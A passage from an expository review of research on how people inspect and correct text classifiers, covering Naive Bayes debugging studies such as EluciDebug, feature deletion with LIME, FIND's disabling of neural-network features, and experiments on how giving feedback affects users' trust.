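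Bilodeau and colleagues have a constructive reply to their own theorem, which is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Trying $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

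$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. In one of the paper's examples, where those features are ten pixels of a possible watermark, a similar chance takes roughly 20,000 runs.

The test can be even simpler for words. To check the header word and the author's name, a debugger runs the model on the post with both, with each one alone and with neither. The outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0 show that either artifact alone is enough to produce a 1, so a repair has to deal with both. Testing every combination of ten suspicious words would take 1,024 runs, which is practical for a small classifier. But someone first has to suspect the right words, and even unreliable scores are an easy way to find candidates.

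## Laboratory studies of people correcting transparent text classifiers

A Naive Bayes classifier scores each class by multiplying together a probability for each word and a term for how common the class is. An explanation that lists these numbers describes the model completely and exactly. From the late 2000s to 2015, researchers centred on Oregon State University used these classifiers to study how people with little or no training in machine learning correct a model. If someone misunderstands a complete and accurate explanation, researchers can attribute the problem to the presentation or the reader, since the explanation itself contains no errors.

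### What people suggest when they can suggest anything

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) gave printed emails and pens to 13 students with no background in computer science. The 122 emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, and a program had sorted them into four folders: personal messages, résumés, company news and bankruptcy. Participants checked the folder for each email and wrote down anything that might improve the program.

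Participants spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. One, from a rule-learning program, was the rule that had decided the folder. The other two, from Naive Bayes, were a list of words counting for and against the folder, and the similar training email that had most supported the choice. Nine participants found the rules easiest to understand. Only four could predict where the program would put a new email after seeing the explanations based on similar emails. The words counting against a folder also confused people, and nobody commented on them favorably.

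Participants made 331 criticisms and suggestions.

| Suggested change | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
| Change a word's weight | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Read the text differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine words | 5% | Treat a first and last name as a unit |
| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
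| Other | 16% | Allow "not" in the rules |

An ordinary spam filter collects none of these suggestions, because it only lets people say that a prediction is wrong. About two thirds of the suggestions concerned single words and their weights, which a Naive Bayes classifier can use. Many of the rest would require new kinds of input. Some also relied on knowledge that no general-purpose system would have, such as who Ken Lay was and why his name mattered to Enron employees.

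A few complaints were about the explanation rather than the model. One participant objected that "points" was the only keyword two emails had in common. The classifier had used all the words, but the display showed only the highest-weighted words the emails shared. A routine that acted on this complaint would have changed the model even though the fault was in the display.

People also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program's choice of folder in 28% of all cases. That 28% consists of 22% where they were right, judged by where the original owner had filed the email, and 6% where they were wrong.

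Stumpf and colleagues then tested whether the suggestions about words would improve a Naive Bayes classifier. They used two folders, 50 training emails, 11 emails with feedback and 371 test emails. Their first method treated the suggestions as constraints, deleting the words people had rejected and forcing the words they had endorsed to count in favour of the folder. Compared with correcting the folder labels alone, this lowered accuracy by about 5% on average when the suggestions came from the keyword explanations, and by about 3% when they came from similar emails. Participants had often named obvious words, such as "enron" for company news, which the classifier had already learned. Other constraints made its probability estimates worse.

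The second method, user co-training, treated each person's chosen words as a small classifier that counted how many of the words for each folder appeared in an email. The program combined this count with the confidence of Naive Bayes, used the result to label unsorted emails, and added the clearest cases to the training data. With the keyword suggestions, this method was more accurate than using labels alone for 11 of the 13 participants. The same advice had lowered accuracy under another update method, so a failed repair does not prove that the advice was bad.

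### Asking why, and getting stuck

User co-training blends the weight a person gives a word with the classifier's own weight, which is a drawback in live use. When Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tried out keyword feedback in real time in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, users were annoyed that the program didn't seem to follow their instructions. The next prototype therefore set each weight almost exactly where the user put it.

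Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, modelled their prototype email program on Whyline, a question-answering tool for programmers. Users could ask nine questions, such as why a message would not go to a certain folder or why so many predictions had just changed. The program answered three of the questions with a row of bars, one per word. The height of each bar, on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Required", showed how likely a message in the folder was to contain that word. When users dragged a bar, the program immediately recalculated every prediction in the inbox and highlighted those that had changed.

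Eleven pairs of students without a computer science background tried the classifier for 40 minutes. The researchers asked for pairs who knew each other so that they would talk about what they were doing. Each pair had 50 Enron messages to file in five folders, each of which held 20 examples. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) analyses the same sessions in more detail.

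The pairs ran into an average of 29 barriers, about twice the number of messages they filed, and were as likely to get stuck at the end of the session as at the start. In 40% of cases they did not know which word to change. In another 28% they could not work out how a change would affect or had affected the other predictions. They had trouble deciding how far or in which direction to move a bar in only 12% of cases. One pair considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn and found a reason to reject each.

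Novice programmers in an earlier study had struggled more with how to use a tool or what its feedback meant. Kulesza and colleagues suggest this is because a programming language has a small number of constructs with different meanings, whereas the email program had one simple control repeated for every word. The program had about 6,000 words according to the 2011 article and about 16,000 according to the 2009 one, too many to search by hand in either case.

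The pairs' most common requests for information, 42% of the total, were for concrete advice on what to change, by how much and with what result. Questions about why the program behaved as it did came second, although the researchers had built it mainly to answer those.

Some corrections also backfired because of what the researchers call the popularity effect. Suppose a pair files many messages about computer systems before turning to the other folders. The classifier then has few examples for those other folders, so it learns them too narrowly and few new messages fit them. If the pair adjusts a word for one of these small folders, the fit can become even narrower, and most of the inbox goes to the systems folder. In this way, a reasonable correction to one message could misfile dozens of others.

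Pairs of women met more barriers in choosing words than pairs of men did, 14 per session compared with 9. The study had only six pairs of women and five of men, so this is weak evidence about women and men in general. Participants who began with more confidence in their abilities met fewer barriers overall.

The study provides little evidence about whether the classifiers improved. Participants were filing other people's mail, so the owners' folders were a poor standard for judging their choices, and the median participant rated their own success at three out of five. According to Kulesza and colleagues, in a later study with less subjective material, people who specified important words got more accurate classifiers than people who only labelled examples.

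### Showing the model's logic or its results

With another prototype, AutoCoder, the researchers could measure the effect of corrections. AutoCoder labels segments of a transcript, a task social scientists otherwise do by hand. A label might say, for example, that a speaker is looking for information or gaining it. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) first asked nine students how they thought such a program worked. Almost all said it looked for single words. After reading explanations on paper, seven mentioned relationships between words or segments and five mentioned probabilities, though they tended to treat a probability as a fixed rule.

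In the main experiment, 74 people each used two of four versions of AutoCoder. Every version listed the features that had most influenced a label, and let people delete them or add their own. The versions differed in what else they displayed:

- The basic version had no further displays.
- The logic version also listed words whose absence had counted, and how many segments each feature could affect.
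- The results version showed the program's confidence in each label, and compared how often the person and the program had used each label.
- The combined version had all of these displays.

For each participant, the researchers compared a classifier trained only on the corrected labels with one that also used the participant's corrections to the explanations. The extra corrections raised F1 significantly only in the results version, by 18% on average, with individual changes ranging from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good, and the average change was not significant.

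It is unclear why the combined version did no better, since it included everything in the successful one. The researchers suspect that the number of displays confused people. They also caution that how they drew each display may have mattered more than whether it concerned logic or results.

Even the more useful displays had the side effect of influencing the feedback that was supposed to correct the model. One participant used the confidence chart to decide doubtful cases, and another felt a need to use the labels equally often.

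### The principles behind EluciDebug

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, which draws on this work. The system looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. Its design follows seven principles, three for explaining the model and four for correcting it.

| Principle | What it asks for | What EluciDebug does |
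|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Do not describe the model as simpler than it is | Sizes each word by the ratio of its actual probabilities in the two folders |
| Be complete | Leave out nothing important that the model uses | Shows all its words and the number of messages in each folder |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation concrete and manageable | Starts with ten words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Lets users add words, remove them or drag their bars |
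| Be reversible | Make harmful changes easy to undo | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Do not appear to ignore corrections | Keeps a correction's strength as training data grow |
| Show incremental changes | Make small effects visible | Marks changed numbers with arrows and changed predictions with a grey background |

A complete explanation of a model that uses thousands of words can overwhelm people, but a list of only the top ten would hide most of what the model uses. EluciDebug avoids this problem by starting with a smaller model that uses only the ten words most informative about the folder, all of which the user can see. In the researchers' tests, going from 10 to 50 automatically chosen words did not improve F1.

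### What happens when a user drags a bar

For a message $d$ and a folder $c$, the classifier computes

$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c)\prod_w \Pr(w \mid c)^{f_w},$$

where $\Pr(c)$ is the folder's share of the training messages and $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the message. The probability of a word in a folder is

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}.$$

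$F_{wc}$ counts the word's occurrences in that folder's training messages, and the sums run over all words in the model. The pseudo-count $p_{wc}$ adds imaginary occurrences, normally 1, so that a word missing from a folder's training messages does not make the whole product zero. Dragging a word's bar up in EluciDebug increases its pseudo-count.

Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and one of them occurs twice. That word's probability in the hockey folder is $(1+2)/(10+40) = 0.06$. If the user raises its pseudo-count from 1 to 9, the probability becomes $(9+2)/(18+40) = 0.19$. If the word's probability in the baseball folder is also 0.06, the word favoured neither folder before the change, but each occurrence now multiplies the odds in favour of hockey by about 3.2.

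Even in a model this simple, correcting one word also affects the other nine slightly, because the denominator grows. A word seen four times in the hockey messages falls from 0.10 to 0.086.

With a fixed pseudo-count, the user's correction would have less effect as the training data grew. If the word's count and the total both doubled, to 4 and 80, its probability would drop to $(9+4)/(18+80) = 0.13$. EluciDebug therefore rescales the pseudo-counts to keep their ratio to the real counts constant. The word's pseudo-count doubles to 18 and the sum of the pseudo-counts doubles to 36, so the probability is again $(18+4)/(36+80) = 0.19$.

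### The hockey and baseball experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Participants had 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible at separating hockey posts from baseball posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection. The classifier started with five labelled posts for each sport, and another 1,185 unlabelled posts were available. Forty participants used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label posts.

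| Average result | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | none |
| Gain in F1 per action, in percentage points | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| F1 with the words used during the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled posts | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program ended up with better classifiers and gained about twice as much from each action. They also rated their version more helpful and did not report a heavier workload.

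Participants who had used the full program scored 52% higher on understanding than the other group. The test asked them to give the reason for each prediction made by an invented classifier for swimming and tennis messages. Both groups did well when the reason was an obvious word. When the word had no natural link to the sport, the full-program group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8. This difference matters for debugging because artifacts are often words of that kind. However, the full-program group also had a chart of the classifier's important words during the test, so part of their advantage may come from reading the chart rather than from a better general understanding.

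Neither group understood the effect of folder size. The groups averaged 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8 on questions about it, and most people in both groups answered none correctly. EluciDebug had shown the folder sizes in a bar graph under every explanation, so people can fail to understand an explanation even when it is accurate and complete.

The advantage in F1 reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers after the sessions, using every word in the labelled posts. The group that could only label posts reached 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the other group. It had supplied almost four times as many labels, but its classifier could use only ten words at a time during the session, so much of the information in those labels went unused.

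The 0.87 came from using the labels with a full vocabulary, without any of the changes people had made to words. It was slightly higher than the 0.85 scored by the classifiers people had carefully adjusted by hand.

Correcting words can still be useful. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the labelling group was never ahead. But labelling is quick, so that group could take more actions in the 30 minutes both groups had. Correcting words makes more sense when examples are scarce or the user needs fine control, such as when someone wants a new email folder to work before it has received many messages.

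The experiment also cannot show how much the explanations contributed. The comparison group had neither the explanations nor the tools for changing words, so the difference in F1 measures their combined effect. Another group would have needed the tools without the explanations to isolate the effect of the explanations, as the debugging-utility measure requires.

Some of the 0.94 may also reflect authors' names, as with the atheism classifier, because EluciDebug could use words from the sender line.

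### Corrections that help locally and harm overall

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that quick feedback encourages people to improve whatever they are looking at, even if this makes the model worse overall. They recruited 25 people with experience or coursework in machine learning, who had more training than participants in the earlier studies. Their model, a random forest that classified film reviews as positive or negative, was also less transparent.

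Each participant decided whether the model should keep using each of 56 words. For each word, the program showed ten examples of its use and the model's F1 scores with and without it. The program calculated these scores on 100 reviews set aside for the purpose, and retrained the model whenever the participant removed a word. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

Average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews that guided the decisions, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the final test. The four-point improvement was therefore misleading, although the fall could be due to chance ($p = 0.230$) and does not prove that the corrections did harm. With only 100 reviews, changing a few predictions noticeably moves the score, so someone who makes 56 decisions while watching it can easily fit the model to the peculiarities of those reviews.

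In a statistical model of participants' decisions, how positive or negative a word was had about three times as much weight as the change in F1. A separate experiment that showed invented scores to 100 crowd workers found a similar pattern. Using common sense about words did not keep the models from getting worse either, perhaps because a word that looks neutral can still help in combination with others.

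To see whether the result depended on the set-up, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations with rules that imitated such users, varying the data, the type of classifier and the way of choosing words. They found no reliable overall benefit. The simulated corrections tended to help when there were 500 examples for training and development, and to hurt when there were 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug results, where people started with ten labelled posts and word corrections lost their advantage once there were many labels and a full vocabulary.

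The comparison is limited because participants in the film-review experiment could only keep or remove words, whereas EluciDebug users added 34.5 words on average and removed 8.2. Adding a word can supply knowledge missing from a small training set, while removing one can only discard information. Wu and colleagues restrict their conclusion to selecting features for text classification. They suggest that people would help more by checking the quality of the training data or analysing errors across the whole model.

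### From transparent models to opaque ones

The misunderstandings in these studies probably carry over to other models. If people overlook folder sizes in a bar graph, or cannot choose among thousands of words, a more complicated model is unlikely to make either task easier. Their successes with Naive Bayes are less likely to carry over, because they could see the numbers that produced the prediction and change them directly, which users of a neural network cannot do.

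Kulesza and colleagues expected their bars to work for other classifiers that add up word weights, such as logistic regression, although correlated words would make the bars harder to explain. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other models would suit EluciDebug.

*LIMEADE* (2020) presents one way to pass word-level advice to an opaque classifier. The user sees a list of weighted features, like those LIME produces, and says which should count for more or less. The method then generates artificial examples that represent those features and retrains the classifier on them. Unlike in EluciDebug, a correction can fail because the list misstates what the model relies on, or because the model learns something other than the user's advice from the artificial examples.

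## Crowd experiments on opaque classifiers and on the people correcting them

People can look at an approximate explanation of an opaque classifier and say what is wrong with it, but developers then have to turn those comments into a change to the model. Two research groups tried this with crowd workers and text classifiers, and measured whether the models improved. Other researchers studied how correcting a model affects the person doing it. Several of those studies used pictures or tables instead of text, and in some of them the model never changed.

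### Deleting words over three rounds

Ribeiro and colleagues gave crowd workers a newsgroup classifier to correct. It was a support vector machine that judged each post by its similarity to training posts, so it had no list of word weights to edit. Instead, the workers marked words in LIME's explanations, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data.

Ten workers each corrected the original classifier, producing ten new ones. Five new workers then corrected each of those, and five more corrected each of the results, so the third round produced 250 classifiers. The researchers tested the classifiers on the web pages about atheism and Christianity. The workers did not know these pages existed, so they could not tailor their deletions to them.

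The original classifier labeled 57.3% of the web pages correctly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that the corrected classifiers did better after every round. Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the average accuracies without giving the numbers, so the nearest exact figure for comparison is 69.0%, the accuracy of the classifier they had cleaned themselves. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of workers' time for each final classifier.

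Accuracy rose more when the workers saw posts chosen to cover many important words than when they saw random posts. They deleted an average of 200 words with the chosen posts and 157 with the random ones. They also largely agreed on what to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were marked by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

This seems to contradict what Wu and colleagues found, since their participants also removed words but did not improve their film-review classifiers. The test data probably explain much of the difference, because deleting a word helps only if the word misleads the model on the test texts. Wu and colleagues tested on reviews from the same source as the training data, where even an odd-looking word could be informative. On the religion web pages, a word like "Posting" was no help.

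In a related experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues showed workers explanations from the original classifier and the cleaned one side by side, and asked which would do better in the real world. Most chose the cleaned classifier, although the original scored higher on the standard test. So people with no training in machine learning could both recognise the bug and reduce it.

The word-deletion experiment had no group that worked without explanations. Workers who just read the posts, or went through a list of common words, might also have deleted "Posting" and "Host". The experiment therefore shows that crowds can repair this model, but not how much of the repair was due to LIME.

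### Switching off parts of a neural network

If people delete words and retrain, the new model may pick up a different artifact. *FIND*, short for "Feature Investigation and Disabling" (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), instead kept the trained network and let people switch off parts of it.

Their main classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern detectors along a text. Each network had 30 detectors, ten each for sequences of two, three and four words. A detector computes a value for every sequence in the text and passes on only the highest. These 30 values are the network's internal features, $\mathbf{f} = (f_1, \ldots, f_{30})$. The last layer turns them into class probabilities:

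$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}).$$

$\mathbf{W}$ is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, and $\mathbf{b}$ contains one constant per class. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the largest weight in a feature's column is in the atheism row, the feature counts towards atheism.

Nothing in the network says what a feature responds to. To find out, FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a value back through the network and divides it among the inputs that produced it. Suppose unit $k$ computes its value from $n$ units in the layer below, using weights $w_{jk}$ and a constant $b_k$. The contribution of unit $j$, whose value is $x_j$, is

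$$z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk} + \frac{b_k}{n}.$$

If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, unit $j$ receives its proportional share:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ keeps the division stable. If $R_k$ is 2 and two units contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. Repeating this step down to the input gives every word a score. People normally explain a prediction by starting from the model's output. FIND starts from one of the 30 features, so the scores show which words activate that feature.

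Each feature's value in these networks comes from a single word sequence in the text, so the result is simple. FIND collects each feature's sequences from all the training texts and displays them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values. One cloud, for a feature that detects two-word sequences, contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

FIND then works in four steps:

1. Ten crowd workers look at each cloud and say which class it is relevant to, or that it could be either. They do not see $\mathbf{W}$.
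2. A program compares the majority's answer with the class that $\mathbf{W}$ favours. If the two differ, it disables the feature. The cloud with "love my" would fail this check if the network counted it towards negative reviews, or if the task was to sort products into categories.
3. To disable features, the program inserts a mask $\mathbf{Q}$ into the last layer:

$$\mathbf{p} = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\bigr).$$

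4. The program retrains the last layer on the original data and leaves the detectors as they were.

$\mathbf{Q}$ has the same shape as $\mathbf{W}$ and starts as all ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Setting a column of $\mathbf{Q}$ to zeros removes the corresponding feature from every prediction.

In an invented example, a feature that responds to authors' names has the value 2 on some post, with weights of 0.8 for atheism and −0.5 for Christianity. It adds 1.6 to the atheism score and subtracts 1.0 from the Christianity score, which multiplies the odds in favour of atheism by $e^{2.6}$, or about 13. If both weights are set to zero, the name has no effect through this feature.

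The final retraining adjusts at most 62 numbers in a network with two classes. Unlike a fully retrained model, the network therefore cannot develop a detector for another artifact. It can still give more weight to any artifact that the remaining features already detect.

### Whether people can judge a word cloud

The method depends on workers being able to tell useful features from useless ones, so Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this first. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews, so that some features would be good and others would reflect coincidences. Workers judged the word clouds, and the researchers ranked the 30 features by how well these answers matched the network's use of them. They then disabled the features in groups of ten.

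| Features disabled | F1, positive or negative restaurant reviews | F1, four product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Disabling the ten features that workers rated best did the most damage in both tasks. The choice of features would not have mattered if the ratings had been noise, so this is good evidence that lay people can interpret the word clouds. The evidence that disabling bad features improves a model is weaker. The gain on restaurant reviews was 0.011, while results varied by about 0.04 between the three networks the researchers trained. On product categories, even the features rated worst were slightly useful.

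The same test failed on another kind of network, an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward. On restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features rated best lowered F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspect that the word clouds misrepresented what these features do, and the workers had only the clouds to judge by.

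### Why the vote missed gender bias

The second experiment was about bias. One set of networks classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. Most of the surgeons in the training data were men and most of the nurses were women, so such networks tend to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Another set classified texts as abusive or not. Racist and sexist texts were labeled abusive in its training data, and networks trained on that data often flag harmless texts about women.

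The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. If "nurse" is the positive class, a false positive is a surgeon whom the network classifies as a nurse. The false-positive gap is

$$\sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\,\text{female}\}} \lvert \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \rvert,$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the false-positive rate on all texts and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the rate on texts with words such as "he" or "she". If the network mistakes 5% of all surgeons for nurses, but 2% of those with male words and 20% of those with female words, the gap is $0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18$. The false-negative gap works in the same way, and zero means that there is no difference.

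| Task and who chose the features | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original network | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language, original network | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
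| Abusive language, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd's choices reduced both gaps on the biographies but increased them on abusive language. The researchers then examined the word clouds and found features that mixed gender with the subject of the task. On the biographies, for example, some features responded to sequences such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". On abusive language, they responded to insulting phrases that mentioned women or girls.

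The vote could not catch these features because the form had no option for saying that a feature supported the right class for partly the wrong reason. The sensible answer for a cloud full of words about female nurses was "nurse". That matched the class the feature supported in the network, so the program kept the feature. The instructions told workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either class, but a worker could follow them exactly and still answer "nurse" because the cloud contained "nursing".

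The mask cannot separate the two reasons either, because it removes a whole column at a time. If a feature responds to both "she" and "nursing", the mask can only keep or remove both responses together.

These features explain why bias remained, but not why it grew on abusive language. The researchers had not expected the increase and did not test what caused it. The crowd may have disabled many features with no clear connection to abuse, leaving the network more dependent on the mixed ones. Retraining the last layer on the same biased texts could then have given those features more weight.

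One annotator went through the clouds again and disabled every feature that prominently involved gender words, even if it also detected something useful. This stricter rule reduced both gaps in both tasks. Accuracy barely fell on the biographies, but for abusive language the annotator had to remove 60% of the features, and F1 for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614.

The annotator also knew exactly what to look for. Once a developer knows the bug is about gender, a search for gender words could replace much of the annotator's work. The crowd's task was more like real debugging, where nobody has a complete list of what might be wrong.

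The researchers also tested the abusive-language networks on Wikipedia comments. The crowd's choices again increased bias. The stricter rule reduced the false-negative gap but left the false-positive gap about the same. These results are weak evidence because the original networks were already poor at finding abuse in these comments, with an F1 of 0.179 for the abusive class.

### Results on unfamiliar texts

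The last experiment again used atheism and Christianity, with networks trained on 863 newsgroup posts. The researchers had removed headers and footers, but the networks still learned to treat names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider as signs of atheism. Based on the crowd's answers, the researchers disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 on newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, while F1 on the religion web pages rose from 0.731 to 0.799, mainly because F1 on atheist pages rose by about 15 points. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same trade-off after cleaning their data by hand.

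The networks for a second task classified clothing reviews as positive or negative, and there was no obvious artifact to remove. Workers' answers led to six features being disabled. One responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often occur in happy reviews by parents but are not praise. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.7% on music reviews and from 79.2% to 79.7% on reviews of mixed products. These gains were statistically significant but small, because most of the original features were already relevant and disabling a few could not change much.

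Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not compare these repairs with disabling the same number of features at random, or with retraining the last layer alone. Their ranking test makes it unlikely that any 14 features would have done as well on the religion pages, but the size of the crowd's contribution remains uncertain.

Another difficulty is the number of human judgments required. Having ten workers judge each of 30 features takes 300 judgments. BERT-base has 768 features before its last layer and would need 7,680. The researchers suggest disabling larger parts of such models, which would require fewer judgments, but each decision might then affect even more patterns. They also warn that the word clouds can expose sensitive material from the training data to everyone who inspects them.

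### Corrections with and without explanations

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) makes the comparison that the word-deletion and FIND experiments lack. It reports two experiments on classifying emails as hockey or baseball, each with 180 crowd workers. The classifier was Naive Bayes, which is not opaque, so the experiments are more about the people correcting a classifier than about opaque models.

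Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and the other half saw only the prediction. Within each half, one third could not give feedback, one third could confirm or correct the label, and one third named three words the classifier should use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it later, but they applied the feedback only after the study, to measure its value.

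| Average accuracy | Model trained on 16 emails | Model trained on 200 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After label feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After word feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Word feedback improved the weak model by almost ten points, even though the update only raised each suggested word's weight by 20% for one sport and lowered it by 20% for the other. But people who had seen explanations gave no better feedback than people who had not. The final models' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between the two groups in both experiments.

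This comes close to measuring debugging utility directly, using accuracy instead of the number of errors repaired, and the result is almost zero. The type of bug matters, though. The weak model had seen too few emails, and anyone who follows sport can name hockey words without knowing which words the model uses. But few people would think to warn a religion classifier about "Posting" unless an explanation had shown them the word. The test emails also came from the same collection as the training emails, so removing an artifact might not have raised test accuracy.

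The explanations influenced which words people chose. With the weak model, 28% of the words suggested by people who saw explanations were among the model's top three for that email, compared with 21% for people who saw none. With the better model, the shares were 52% and 40%. People may have recognised good words when they saw them, or just picked what was highlighted.

### Frustration and false hopes

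In the experiment with the weak model, people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the least satisfied. This is unsurprising, since being shown what is wrong with a model without being able to respond seems likely to annoy people. Explanations increased frustration and reduced both trust and willingness to use the model. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effects.

However, the two effects appear to have been separate. Smith-Renner and colleagues found no sign that explanations were especially frustrating for people who could not respond. Participants' comments suggested that the model's quality frustrated them instead. Those who saw explanations often complained about the words the model had used, while the others were more likely to mention its mistakes.

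With the better model, average frustration fell from 3.9 to 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and neither explanations nor feedback affected it significantly. People who had to name important words without seeing which ones the model relied on did trust it less than people who received no explanation and gave no feedback. The researchers suggest that people may not want to give detailed advice if they can't see why the model needs it.

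In both experiments, participants in every group thought it was important to be able to give feedback, with average ratings of 6.4 and 6.3 out of 7. However, they might not give feedback regularly without pay.

Many also expected the model to improve by itself. After the session with the weak model, the researchers showed participants an email that the model had misclassified and asked how it would classify the email now. Among people who had given feedback, 82% thought it would get the email right, as did 53% of those who had given none. Some explained that these programs get better the more they work, and one participant mentioned a machine gaining consciousness. Only 13% of the people who had given no feedback pointed out that the model had nothing to learn from.

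Such beliefs could be a problem when end users correct a deployed model. A user who thinks the program learns from every mistake may see no need to report one, or may assume that it was already fixed after an earlier report.

### Whether correcting a model reduces trust in it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 participants review 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of the images.

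Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system learned from their corrections between rounds. The others only said whether the system got each picture right, and were told nothing about it learning. People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. The effect on trust was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust scores. It did not depend on whether the system's accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell over the three rounds.

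Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that repairing a mistake makes it easier to remember, because fixing a wrong picture takes more effort than approving a correct one. Their experiment could not test this properly because the group that edited boxes was also the only one that believed the system was learning.

A newer study, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separates the two by adding the missing groups. Some people edited boxes without expecting updates, and others expected updates without editing. Believing the system was learning made no significant difference. People who edited boxes thought the system had changed for the worse compared with people who only judged the pictures, which fits the memory explanation.

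The experiment, which had 107 participants, gave only weak support to the main finding from 2020. The difference in estimated accuracy was at the edge of statistical significance, and the difference in trust was not significant. The analysis therefore does not support the abstract's statement that feedback lowered trust. The experiment was also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups consisted of participants from the original study.

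The 2026 paper also includes two experiments with text, which are more relevant to debugging language models. A Naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and showed the five words that had contributed most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also rewrote the list. Correcting the classifier did not reduce trust in it among the 144 crowd workers in one experiment or the 94 students in the other.

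Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference is that a face is either in a box or not, while people can reasonably disagree about the five most important words. Correcting a word list may therefore feel more like teaching the system one's own view than correcting its mistakes. They acknowledge they did not vary this directly. The word lists also explained the text classifier's predictions, while a box around a face is closer to the prediction itself.

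In the experiment with the weak hockey classifier, people who suggested words rated the model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, but they trusted it more.

In the text experiments, participants in every group thought the classifier became more accurate from round to round, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Even those who gave no feedback, and had no reason to expect an update, thought it had improved. The researchers suggest that participants gradually came to accept the classifier's reasoning. Whatever the cause, a person's impression that a model is improving is poor evidence that a correction has worked.

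### Following the model's judgment

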